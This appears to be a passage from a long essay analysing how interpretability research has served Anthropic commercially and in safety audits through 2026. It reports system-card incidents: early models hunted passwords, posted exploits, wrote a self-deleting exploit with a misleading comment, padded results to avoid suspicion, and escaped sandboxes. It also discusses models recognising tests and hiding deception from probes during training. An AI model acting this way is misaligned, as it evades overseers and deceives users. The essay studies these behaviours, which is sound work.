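In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Anthropic researchers described a design that needs less computation. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to more computationally intensive ones. The researchers also trained probes on Claude's activations and combined the probes' outputs with those of the separate classifiers. Claude already computes these activations as it writes its answer, so a probe adds very little work. The system needed one-fortieth of the computation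 of the researchers' baseline and refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. The probes account for only part of the reduction in computation, which comes from the combined design.

Anthropic benefits from this in the way Amodei described, though the customer gets a cheaper and less irritating product and never sees an explanation. The public also benefits if companies leave the filters on because they cost little to run. Probes meet the third condition of the incentive argument better than loan explanations do, because rivals would be copying a safety measure.

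Also in January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work had informed the use of probes against misuse in Google's products. This is the best evidence that commercial pressure and safety can go together in interpretability. It is weak evidence that Anthropic's advantage led Google to use probes, because both companies needed a less expensive way to deal with misuse, the two companies' papers appeared within days of each other, and DeepMind already had an interpretability team.

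The probes also fall short of what Amodei asked rivals to build. They detect known kinds of dangerous request, which developers can collect examples of. Training a probe to detect a hidden plan would be much harder.

Anthropic has also invested in interpretability outside the company. In April 2025, shortly before Amodei published his essay, it joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, led by the venture firm Menlo Ventures. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has since worked on using them in training. Strad, a recent graduate who summarised the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as Anthropic's first investment in another company. Amodei thanks Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, among others, for comments on the essay.

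Strad sees the investment as a sign of how seriously Anthropic treats safety, and the success of companies like Goodfire as a reason for people worried about job prospects to enter the field. That success would count as a benefit under the break-even test, because researchers who can earn a living from interpretability may stay in it. The investment is ambiguous evidence about motives, since a company that only wanted better products would make it too.

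### The public offering

Anthropic's finances became public in 2026. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), the company submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, published it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The shares began trading later that month in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

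On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to newmoney, the founders also present devotion to this mission as a key competitive advantage because it attracts talented staff and keeps the company focused. This claim is broader than Amodei's in 2025, since a reputation for safety can attract employees and customers even if interpretability tools are never used to explain loan decisions.

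Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees the business differently. He reads its core plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz is a critic with strong views on the danger of AI, and lawyers write prospectuses to limit liability. But if he is right about the plan, Anthropic's most important advantage is speed, and the ability to explain its models is secondary at best.

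Anthropic still cites interpretability when it raises money. Its May 2026 funding announcement listed safety and interpretability research among the uses of the new capital, along with more computing power and product expansion, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei promised, on the day Anthropic went public, to keep investing in safety research, alignment and interpretability. Neither report gives an amount for this research.

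### Where the money goes

The simplest argument for selling interpretability is that the income can pay for more of it. That argument was stronger in 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion. The company has since received about $79.4 billion from the offering alone, so it can afford a larger interpretability team whether or not the team's work sells.

Income might still protect the research when money is tight. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing capacity. Managers will find it harder to cut a team that lowers the cost of every conversation than one that only publishes papers.

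The same money also pays for stronger models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, an extra $1 billion in revenue from customers who had been waiting for explanations would come with about $550 million of such spending. Some of this would only serve the new customers, but the rest could train the next Claude. By early November, the company had contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, which Rijo describes as commitments for computing power. The proceeds of the largest share sale on record would cover less than a tenth of that amount.

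Interpretability has probably done little so far to speed up Anthropic by increasing adoption of its models. The company's revenue grew 14-fold in a year because of coding and office work, and investors would almost certainly have funded the next model anyway. For the same reason, the claim that commercial use sustains interpretability research is probably weak too. If interpretability opened up markets in medicine or finance, the speedup would be larger and the claim stronger.

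### What a commercial edge does to the research

The effect on which research gets done may matter more than the money. A team whose results sell will be under pressure to produce more of what sells. Probes for dangerous requests lower costs in the short term, while a method for finding a model's hidden goals may take years to develop and, if it works, its first result could be a reason to delay a product. Work on probes can crowd out work on hidden goals even if everyone acts in good faith.

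If an interpretability finding gives Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI, the company also has a commercial reason not to publish it, separate from the safety review Olah described in 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished finding was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was profitable. The circuit-tracing release and the paper on classifiers show that Anthropic has continued to publish useful methods, but not whether it has withheld others.

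Anthropic's structure gives it some protection from shareholders who might want more secrecy. A company controlled by its co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. Investors who bought shares in November therefore can't force the founders to treat interpretability as a trade secret. The founders can publish even if it reduces profit, but they own shares too, and they still decide whether to publish each paper.

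## What interpretability has added to safety checks, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, Potts could name improvements to models from interpretability, but no safety success. Anthropic's researchers had already begun to test more directly whether the tools help an auditor. They hid a flaw in a model and asked people to find it.

### A planted objective

Marks and colleagues reported the experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). It resembled the auditing game that Olah's team had played with image models in 2019. Amodei cited the experiment in his April 2025 essay.

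The hidden objective concerned reward models. In RLHF, developers often train a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. This reward model makes mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers invented a set of these mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and wrote documents presenting them as established findings. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes and not to reveal its objective. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

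Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them had its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

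It is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed to this success. The teams that succeeded had access to both the model's internals and the training data, and the team that failed had neither. The training data included the invented documents, which described the mistakes in plain English, so anyone who found one had most of the answer. Sparse autoencoders helped some teams, but a team could also find the answer by searching text. To separate the effects of the two kinds of access, the researchers would have needed one team with only the internals and another with only the training data. Ordinary questioning did worst, though a single failed team is weak evidence.

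The teams also had only a flawed model to examine, so the experiment did not test whether they could clear a healthy one.

### Interpretability in release reviews

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on how they tested it. Anthropic first included mechanistic interpretability in these tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it was trying new interpretability methods to find problems that standard tests might miss, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 4.6 improves agentic performance and model safety* (2026).

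Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, gave a much fuller account. The model was Anthropic's most capable at the time, and the company was worried enough about it to add a new check. For 24 hours, it kept an early version out of the programming tools its staff use while people from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments. They found no evidence of coherent hidden goals, and Anthropic started using the model internally on 24 February.

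Anthropic concedes that the 24-hour review caught none of the most concerning behaviour, which was found later. Early versions of the model searched computer memory for passwords they had no permission to use, posted details of a security exploit on public websites, and in a few cases hid what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all in early versions.

Part of the reason is that such behaviour was rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Even at one in a million, a reviewer would have to read about 3 million ordinary transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Anthropic's main behavioural audit has 2,300 sessions. The rate in those sessions could be much higher, because an AI investigator tries to provoke bad behaviour, but Anthropic found that the investigator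 struggled to imitate the very long working sessions in which such behaviour occurred.

In principle, interpretability should help most here. If a model carries signs of a dangerous tendency even when it is behaving well, an auditor could detect the tendency without waiting for the one transcript in a million that reveals it. The 24-hour review is some evidence that the tools could not yet do this, although it was short and the reviewers were looking for the most blatant failures.

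### Explaining the cover-ups

Interpretability researchers had more success once they had an incident to explain. In one case, the model needed to edit files it lacked permission to edit, and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It wrote the exploit to delete itself afterwards and added a comment with a plausible reason, that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. But features that the researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation" were active as the model ran the clean-up. An activation verbalizer, a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions, produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for the same step.

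In another case, the researchers could distinguish an accident from a plan. A user had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Anthropic concluded that the search was an accident and that the deception began after it.

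An investigator would care about that difference and might not be able to determine it from the transcript alone. The cover-up itself was visible without special tools, since the model had written that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". In both cases, interpretability helped explain misconduct that Anthropic could already see.

The explanations also depend on what a feature's label means. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a way around the filter, and features related to secrecy and policy violations were active. Yet the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check but did not show that it represented this as wrong. The same doubt applies to the self-deleting exploit, where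 a feature for concealment might be active simply because the code conceals something. In its summary, Anthropic states more confidently than in some of its case studies that early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive.

Steering experiments made the labels look even less straightforward. When researchers strengthened the model's feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a session where it had hunted for passwords, the model hunted less and refused more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the hunting, because the model did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the dangerous act and a negative judgement of it. A high reading could therefore come before either misconduct or a refusal, and an alarm based on this feature alone would not distinguish between them.

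When researchers strengthened the model's patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed, it deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Strengthening patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. This would have been difficult to learn from transcripts, and it is useful to know because an auditor guessing from human behaviour might well have watched for anger instead.

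### Watching a model in training

Anthropic also used features to look for problems while Mythos Preview was in training. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then measured how strongly each was active in samples of the model's work. They flagged a transcript if a feature's activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. Researchers then reviewed the most worrying groups.

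If the transcripts resemble the reference set, a threshold of this kind flags about 1% of them for each feature, even when the model never misbehaves. The features narrow the search, and Claude and the human reviewers then judge the flagged transcripts.

One flagged transcript involved a task that required deleting files. A bug in the training environment had left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A reader of the transcript would probably have seen nothing wrong, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general.

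Anthropic reports that it sometimes fixed training problems it had found using the features, but never trained the model on the feature readings themselves. The fixes are the clearest case in these system cards of interpretability changing a model before release. Anthropic doesn't say how many fixes it made or measure how much they improved the model's behaviour.

### Comparisons with cheaper methods

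A simpler, text-only review of the same training run found the more serious problem. The model being trained occasionally got around network restrictions to download material that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. For the review, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour.

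Searching text was also more useful than studying features for finding out why behaviour had changed. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview before and after the later stages of training, and found that cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased, while deception and destructive actions had fallen modestly. The researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases they got further by searching the training data for key phrases and commands, and found examples that had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

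That fits the experiment with the planted objective, where the training data contained the answer almost word for word. It also fits Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025. Even the technique that Anthropic uses in its routine audits and credits to the hidden-objectives paper is behavioural, since the investigator can have the model write in the voice of someone other than its usual assistant.

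The best argument for examining a model's internals is that reading its text may stop being enough for safety checks. In one training episode, a user asked Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, a kind of small program. It used macros anyway and began its script with a label saying it had used none. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to fooling a grader, but the model's written reasoning did not. A careful programmer could have caught the false label by reading the code, and Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning had influenced what the model wrote. The example is therefore more persuasive as a warning about future models than as proof that interpretability tools were needed for this one.

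In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that only read text will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

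### When a model recognises a test

Test results mean less if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. The model's output may mention the possibility of a test, but it may also give no sign of this.

In Mythos Preview's behavioural audit, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without mentioning it in the text. In records of ordinary internal use, Anthropic found the same signs in 7 of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3%. The model therefore recognised tests far more often than it mistook real work for a test, though Anthropic notes that such mistakes could be more common where the stakes are higher. These figures are rough because Anthropic's two measures of recognition agreed only weakly.

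Researchers then suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in an early version of the model and repeated the tests. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even so, it behaved better overall than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had under ordinary conditions. This suggested that recognising tests had not greatly inflated the model's results, which a purely behavioural test probably could not have shown.

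Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos Preview report. According to All Things How, suppressing the signs of recognition in this model increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic acknowledged that the finding needed more work and that it had not fully resolved the matter before release.

### What the findings changed

A safety check lowers risk only if someone acts on it. The benefit of interpretability in an audit is roughly

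r = d × u × a

Here *d* is the risk of catastrophe from dangerous flaws in the model, *u* is the share of those flaws that interpretability catches and other methods miss, and *a* is the chance that the developer acts effectively on the finding. As an invented example, suppose *d* is 5 percentage points, *u* is 20% and *a* is 50%. Interpretability then removes 0.5 points of risk. If commercial pressure lowers *a* to 10%, the same tools remove only 0.1 points.

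These system cards describe no release that Anthropic stopped because of what it found inside a model. It did restrict Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners, but largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic reported the Opus 4.7 finding and put the model on sale. It also released Mythos 5, though it reported in June that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these were transgressive.

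This does not prove that Anthropic ignores bad news. The findings were mixed, most of the severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic had changed its training in response to them. Overall risk can also be low even when one test gives a worrying result. But a can be high only if a finding is able to delay a release, and by late 2026 there was no published example of an interpretability finding that had done so.

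Real incidents had a clearer effect on Anthropic's official view of the danger. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of greater uncertainty after the company had disclosed incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests. Interpretability was used afterwards to help explain those incidents. Lindsey describes a growing need for such investigations, which often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

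That work may still lower risk if it shows developers how to prevent the next incident. But it is closer to an accident investigation than to the pre-release scan Amodei had in mind, and learning from an accident afterward is little use if the first one is a catastrophe.

Anthropic does not rely on interpretability alone to argue that its models have no severe, pervasive flaw that it has failed to notice. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four grounds for this view: the company's alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the way it trained the models in question. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

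Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Both models did very well in a test of whether they would stay inside a deliberately weak sandbox. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

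Some of that improvement is probably real, since Anthropic had good reason to work on the problem after the summer's incidents. Interpretability could help determine how much of it comes from models recognising the test. Anthropic listed interpretability research among its sources of evidence, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

### A list of unspoken words

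*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which may help auditors who don't know what they are looking for. The lens lists words that a model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them.

The method starts from the activations at one layer, h. Researchers calculate how a small change in h would alter the activations at the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this over many positions in 1,000 sample texts:

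J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying h by J gives a rough forecast of how h will influence the model's later output. The model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for each token, then converts the forecast into a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally disposed to output and filters out what comes next in any one sentence.

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 code with a bug in it, the list showed that the model had noticed the bug. In alignment evaluations, the lists included words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the model wrote nothing similar. The researchers also tried the tool on two models trained to misbehave. For a model that wrote malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick". The other model, much like the one in the 2025 auditing game, had learned to get high scores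 from biased reward models, and its lists included "reward" and "bias".

This partly answers the question the auditing game left open, because the words came from the model's activations and not from its training data. But the test was not blind, and "bias" is an obvious clue to someone who knows about the reward models but much less obvious to an auditor who sees it among hundreds of other words. A new game in which teams had the J-lens but no access to the training data would be far better evidence.

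The J-lens also has blind spots. It looks only for concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. More fundamentally, Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a model's features lie outside the part the J-lens reads, and that the model can still write fluently and draw many simple inferences when that part is suppressed. A harmful plan that takes several steps of reasoning would probably leave traces in the part the J-lens reads, but a harmful habit might not.

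The paper demonstrates the tool in research. Its results came too late to affect the release of Sonnet 4.5, which had already been on sale for most of a year.

### Can outsiders check?

Almost everything known about Claude's internals comes from Anthropic, which chooses the cases, labels the features and sells the model. Anthropic also relies heavily on Claude to do the checking. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that when most evaluators come from the same family of models, their agreement may just reflect shared assumptions. The post describes the system card as thorough and honest about its limits, but says some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant.

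The objection applies to interpretability as well. Claude helped decide which flagged transcripts from Mythos Preview's training researchers should read, so a blind spot in Claude could have kept them from seeing some of those transcripts. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a draft of the alignment section of its report on Opus 4.7. According to All Things How, the review noted that Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure and that some of the evidence was thin. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing those criticisms, but a review by its own model is not independent.

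Anthropic's better reply is to release its methods. Anyone can look up J-lens results for open models on the public website Neuronpedia. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example. Together with the circuit-tracing software from 2025, these resources let outsiders test whether the tools work, but not whether Anthropic's reports about Claude are correct. If Anthropic had mislabelled the "strategic manipulation" feature, for example, nobody outside the company could find out by studying another model.

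Anthropic also invited experts to comment on the J-lens paper and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experts included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, and that Anthropic changed its report partly in response. This is more scrutiny than most company research gets before publication. But it addressed whether Claude fits a theory of the human mind, which is a different question from whether a particular model is safe to release.

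Outside organisations do test the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two evaluation organisations, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic describes the outside alignment assessments of Mythos Preview as behavioural. Such tests can uncover problems, as when outside evaluators found that Mythos Preview, if started partway through an act of sabotage, was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. But a behavioural test cannot confirm an account of what happened inside the model.

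Outside evaluation has also raised doubts about one of Anthropic's own judgements. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently conclude that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its threshold for speeding up AI research, though he tentatively accepts the company's view that the risk from misalignment is low. The dispute does not concern features or circuits, and it was possible only because METR had enough access to make its own estimate.

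Interpretability has no equivalent yet. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some of its audit private, since future models might learn the scenarios from published descriptions and recognise them. But it could still show the material to auditors in confidence. To check the company's account of a cover-up, an auditor would need the transcript, the model's activations, the data behind the feature labels, and the freedom to publish a different conclusion.

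## Using interpretability to change how models are trained

A developer who can read signs of deception in a model's activations can also train the model until those signs disappear. Amodei advises developers to be very hesitant about doing this with production models, in the eighth footnote to "The Urgency of Interpretability". He wants interpretability to work like a test set, which researchers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned a subject or just memorised answers. RLHF and Constitutional AI are like the training set. Interpretability checks whether they worked, but the check stops being independent once developers train on it.

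The footnote also warns, more mildly, that even developers who never train on the readings shouldn't adjust training in response to them too often during one production run. Each adjustment passes a little information about the test to the training process, though far more slowly than training on the readings directly.

### How a model can pass without improving

Suppose a developer trains a model on a task and subtracts a penalty when a probe detects deception:

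score = task reward − β(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the direction the probe reads, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model can raise its score by giving up deception, or by continuing to deceive people while the internal trace of the deception moves to a direction the probe doesn't read. The developer sees a reading of zero in both cases, so the reading can't distinguish them. For example, with two dimensions and w = (1, 0), activations of (3, 0) give a reading of 3, while (0, 3) gives 0 even though the pattern is just as strong. In a large model, the trace could move to any of a huge number of directions at nearly right angles to the one the probe reads.

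*The Obfuscation Atlas* describes a realistic coding environment in which models cheat by writing the expected test answers into their code. Training against a deception detector in that environment could produce either an honest model or one that hides its deception from the detector.

Selecting models by their scan results also makes the scan less reliable, though more slowly than training on the scan does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training method always produces deceptive models and that a scan misses each one with a probability of 20%. A developer who scans once has a 20% chance of being fooled. A developer who retrains and rescans up to ten times, stopping at the first clean result, has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, without ever training on the scan.

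### Tracing a fault to its data

The leak is smallest when developers use interpretability to find and fix the cause of a fault. Anthropic researchers used it to find why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language.

Their tool was a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA contains two copies of the model under study. One is the verbalizer that Anthropic also used on Mythos Preview. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the verbalizer's English description and tries to recover the activations. Researchers train both to minimise

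‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but they also invented details, so the researchers looked for themes that recurred and checked them by other means.

In the language cases, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of another language, such as Russian, well before it began to reply. One English prompt mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian even after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

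Repairing data like this puts very little pressure on the model to evade the tool, because the model gets no reward for changing what the verbalizer reads. The benefit is also modest, since users could already see the fault. A search for English prompts paired with foreign-language responses would have found the bad data without the NLA, though the NLA gave the researchers a reason to run that search.

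### Persona vectors

Developers can also use interpretability to screen data before training. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, does this with small open models for character traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up.

They start with a description of a trait in ordinary language, and the rest is automatic, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, for example to flatter the user or to be frank. The model under study answers the same questions under both. The researchers average its activations over each group of answers and subtract:

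v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

The result, v, is the persona vector. It is simpler than a sparse autoencoder's dictionary because the researchers choose the trait in advance and look for one direction.

Chen and colleagues screen a training example by comparing its response with the one the model would have given to the same prompt. If the example's response measures 2.0 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own measures 0.5, the difference of 1.5 suggests that training on the example would push the model towards sycophancy. They found that these differences predicted how a data set would change a model's traits. In real chat data, the method also found harmful examples that a language model reading the text had missed.

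Screening makes later checks with the same vector less informative, even though it doesn't reward the model for a low reading. If some examples teach sycophancy in a form the vector doesn't detect, they pass the filter. The trained model may then be sycophantic in the same way, and an auditor using the same vector will miss it.

The vectors can also steer a model. Developers add a multiple of v to the activations:

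h → h + αv

A negative α suppresses the trait in a finished model. Chen and colleagues found that this worked but tended to lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. So they tried adding the unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards, a method they call preventative steering and compare to a vaccine.

Preventative steering works because training changes a model only as much as fitting the data requires. If the data contain flattering answers and the added vector already makes the model flatter people, training changes its parameters less in that direction. When the developer removes the vector, the trait goes too. The researchers tested the method on data that ordinarily corrupt a model, such as the set of mistaken medical answers that *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* reuses. Steering during training kept the traits much closer to their starting levels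 and preserved general ability better than suppressing the traits afterwards.

The researchers aimed to preserve general ability in these experiments and did not report that steering had raised it. Steering during training weakens the independent check more than screening does, because the parameters have adapted to an artificial push along v. A low reading on v after such training could mean that the trait is absent or that the model has learned to offset the push, so an auditor would want to use a different tool.

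### Rewarding what a probe reads

Goodfire, the interpretability company in which Anthropic invested in 2025, has gone further by using probes to reward a model during reinforcement learning (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, *Features as Rewards*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This is one version of the feedback Olah hoped for in 2019, which would cover a model's process as well as its answers.

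They chose false statements because these are hard to check. A program can verify a sum, but checking a biography takes an expert or an AI system that searches the web. Their method relies on earlier findings that a model's activations often indicate that a claim is false even when the model states it.

The researchers had Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, write long factual answers. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled the claims as supported or false. The researchers used these labels to train one probe that locates factual claims in the text and another that estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then scored the retraction or correction. The reward was their score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, so a correction that scored well with the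 probes but was gibberish received almost no reward.

In one example the researchers selected, the model wrote that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times. It then stopped, said it should check that, and gave the number as seven.

The full method reduces false claims by 58%. For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes about 90 on its own, and 42 when probes monitor it and its own corrections are inserted into the text as it writes. Much of the improvement comes from the insertions, because a model that has just corrected itself is more careful afterward. With the same monitoring but no reinforcement learning, the original model makes about 69. Training and choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections account for the further drop from 69 to 42. The insertions also make the answers slightly less informative, with about 7% fewer factual claims.

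### Why the probes survived

Prasad and colleagues thought the reward probes might stop working on the trained model. They tested this by using the probes to choose among corrections, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The success rates were essentially the same. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single 360-step training run on one small model, and the researchers say more training could change the result.

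Their main precaution was to run the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes a correction, and the probes examine the frozen copy's activations as it processes that correction. The trained model therefore gains nothing by changing its own activations. It can still find wording that misleads the frozen copy, but in these experiments writing better corrections seems to have been easier.

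*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, presents this as evidence that training on interpretability need not make it less useful for monitoring. That is fair for false claims, because they appear in the text that the frozen copy reads. It is much less reassuring for deception, because the frozen copy responds to what the other model wrote and contains no record of what that model was planning at the time. To penalise a hidden plan, developers would have to read the activations of the model being trained, and would lose the protection of using a frozen copy.

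### The case for taking the risk

Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, sets out a larger ambition in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Amodei had compared AI to a bus that people can steer, but McGrath thinks the steering wheel isn't properly connected. He argues that developers train by guesswork. They choose data, train a model, test it and try again, with no way to steer the model while it is learning.

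McGrath gives the example of a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. He breaks the update from one text into labelled features, which include maths, pirate speech, encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". Developers currently have to accept all of these lessons or none, and he wants them to be able to keep the maths and discard the pirate speech.

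McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the pirate direction from each update, fails because the model finds another way to represent what it is learning from the data. He reports that other methods have worked so far, and groups them under the principle of not fighting the training process. He imagines that a language model with a written constitution could eventually watch each update and decide which lessons another model should learn.

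This would matter for safety because training data can teach a model things nobody intended. McGrath cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. If developers could see this happening during training, they could stop it, and audits would have fewer problems to find.

He takes footnote 8 seriously and proposes training with some interpretability tools and testing with others. Tools used in training run on every example, so they have to use little compute. A test before release happens once, so it can use slower and more expressive tools, including AI agents that investigate a model for a long time. Goodfire concedes that this is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it near a frontier training run. It also concedes that the tools may rest on the same assumptions, such as superposition,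 in which case a model that goes undetected by one may go undetected by the others.

Anthropic's tools show how this could happen. The autoencoder for Mythos Preview read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card. The NLA for Opus 4.6 read from about the same depth. Both kinds of tool might miss a harmful tendency represented mainly in other layers.

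The testing tools would also have to be good. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new round of the auditing game with the planted objective. Automated auditors with an NLA identified the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This is a real advance and provides the clean comparison that the original game lacked, but the best of these auditors still failed in about 85% of attempts.

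### Cure or concealment?

In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion of the company's plans, critics argued that training on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. One participant, who took no position on Goodfire, defended the general idea. He thought some kinds of AI might be much safer if their rewards depended on what was happening inside them, and gave human compassion as a possible natural example.

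The formula for the benefit of audits, d × u × a, helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Here d × u is the risk from flaws that only interpretability catches, and a is the chance that the developer acts effectively on the finding. Now suppose the developer trains against those flaws with the same tool. Training cures a share k of them and conceals the rest from the tool, so the benefit is d × u × k. Training on the signal is better when

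k > a

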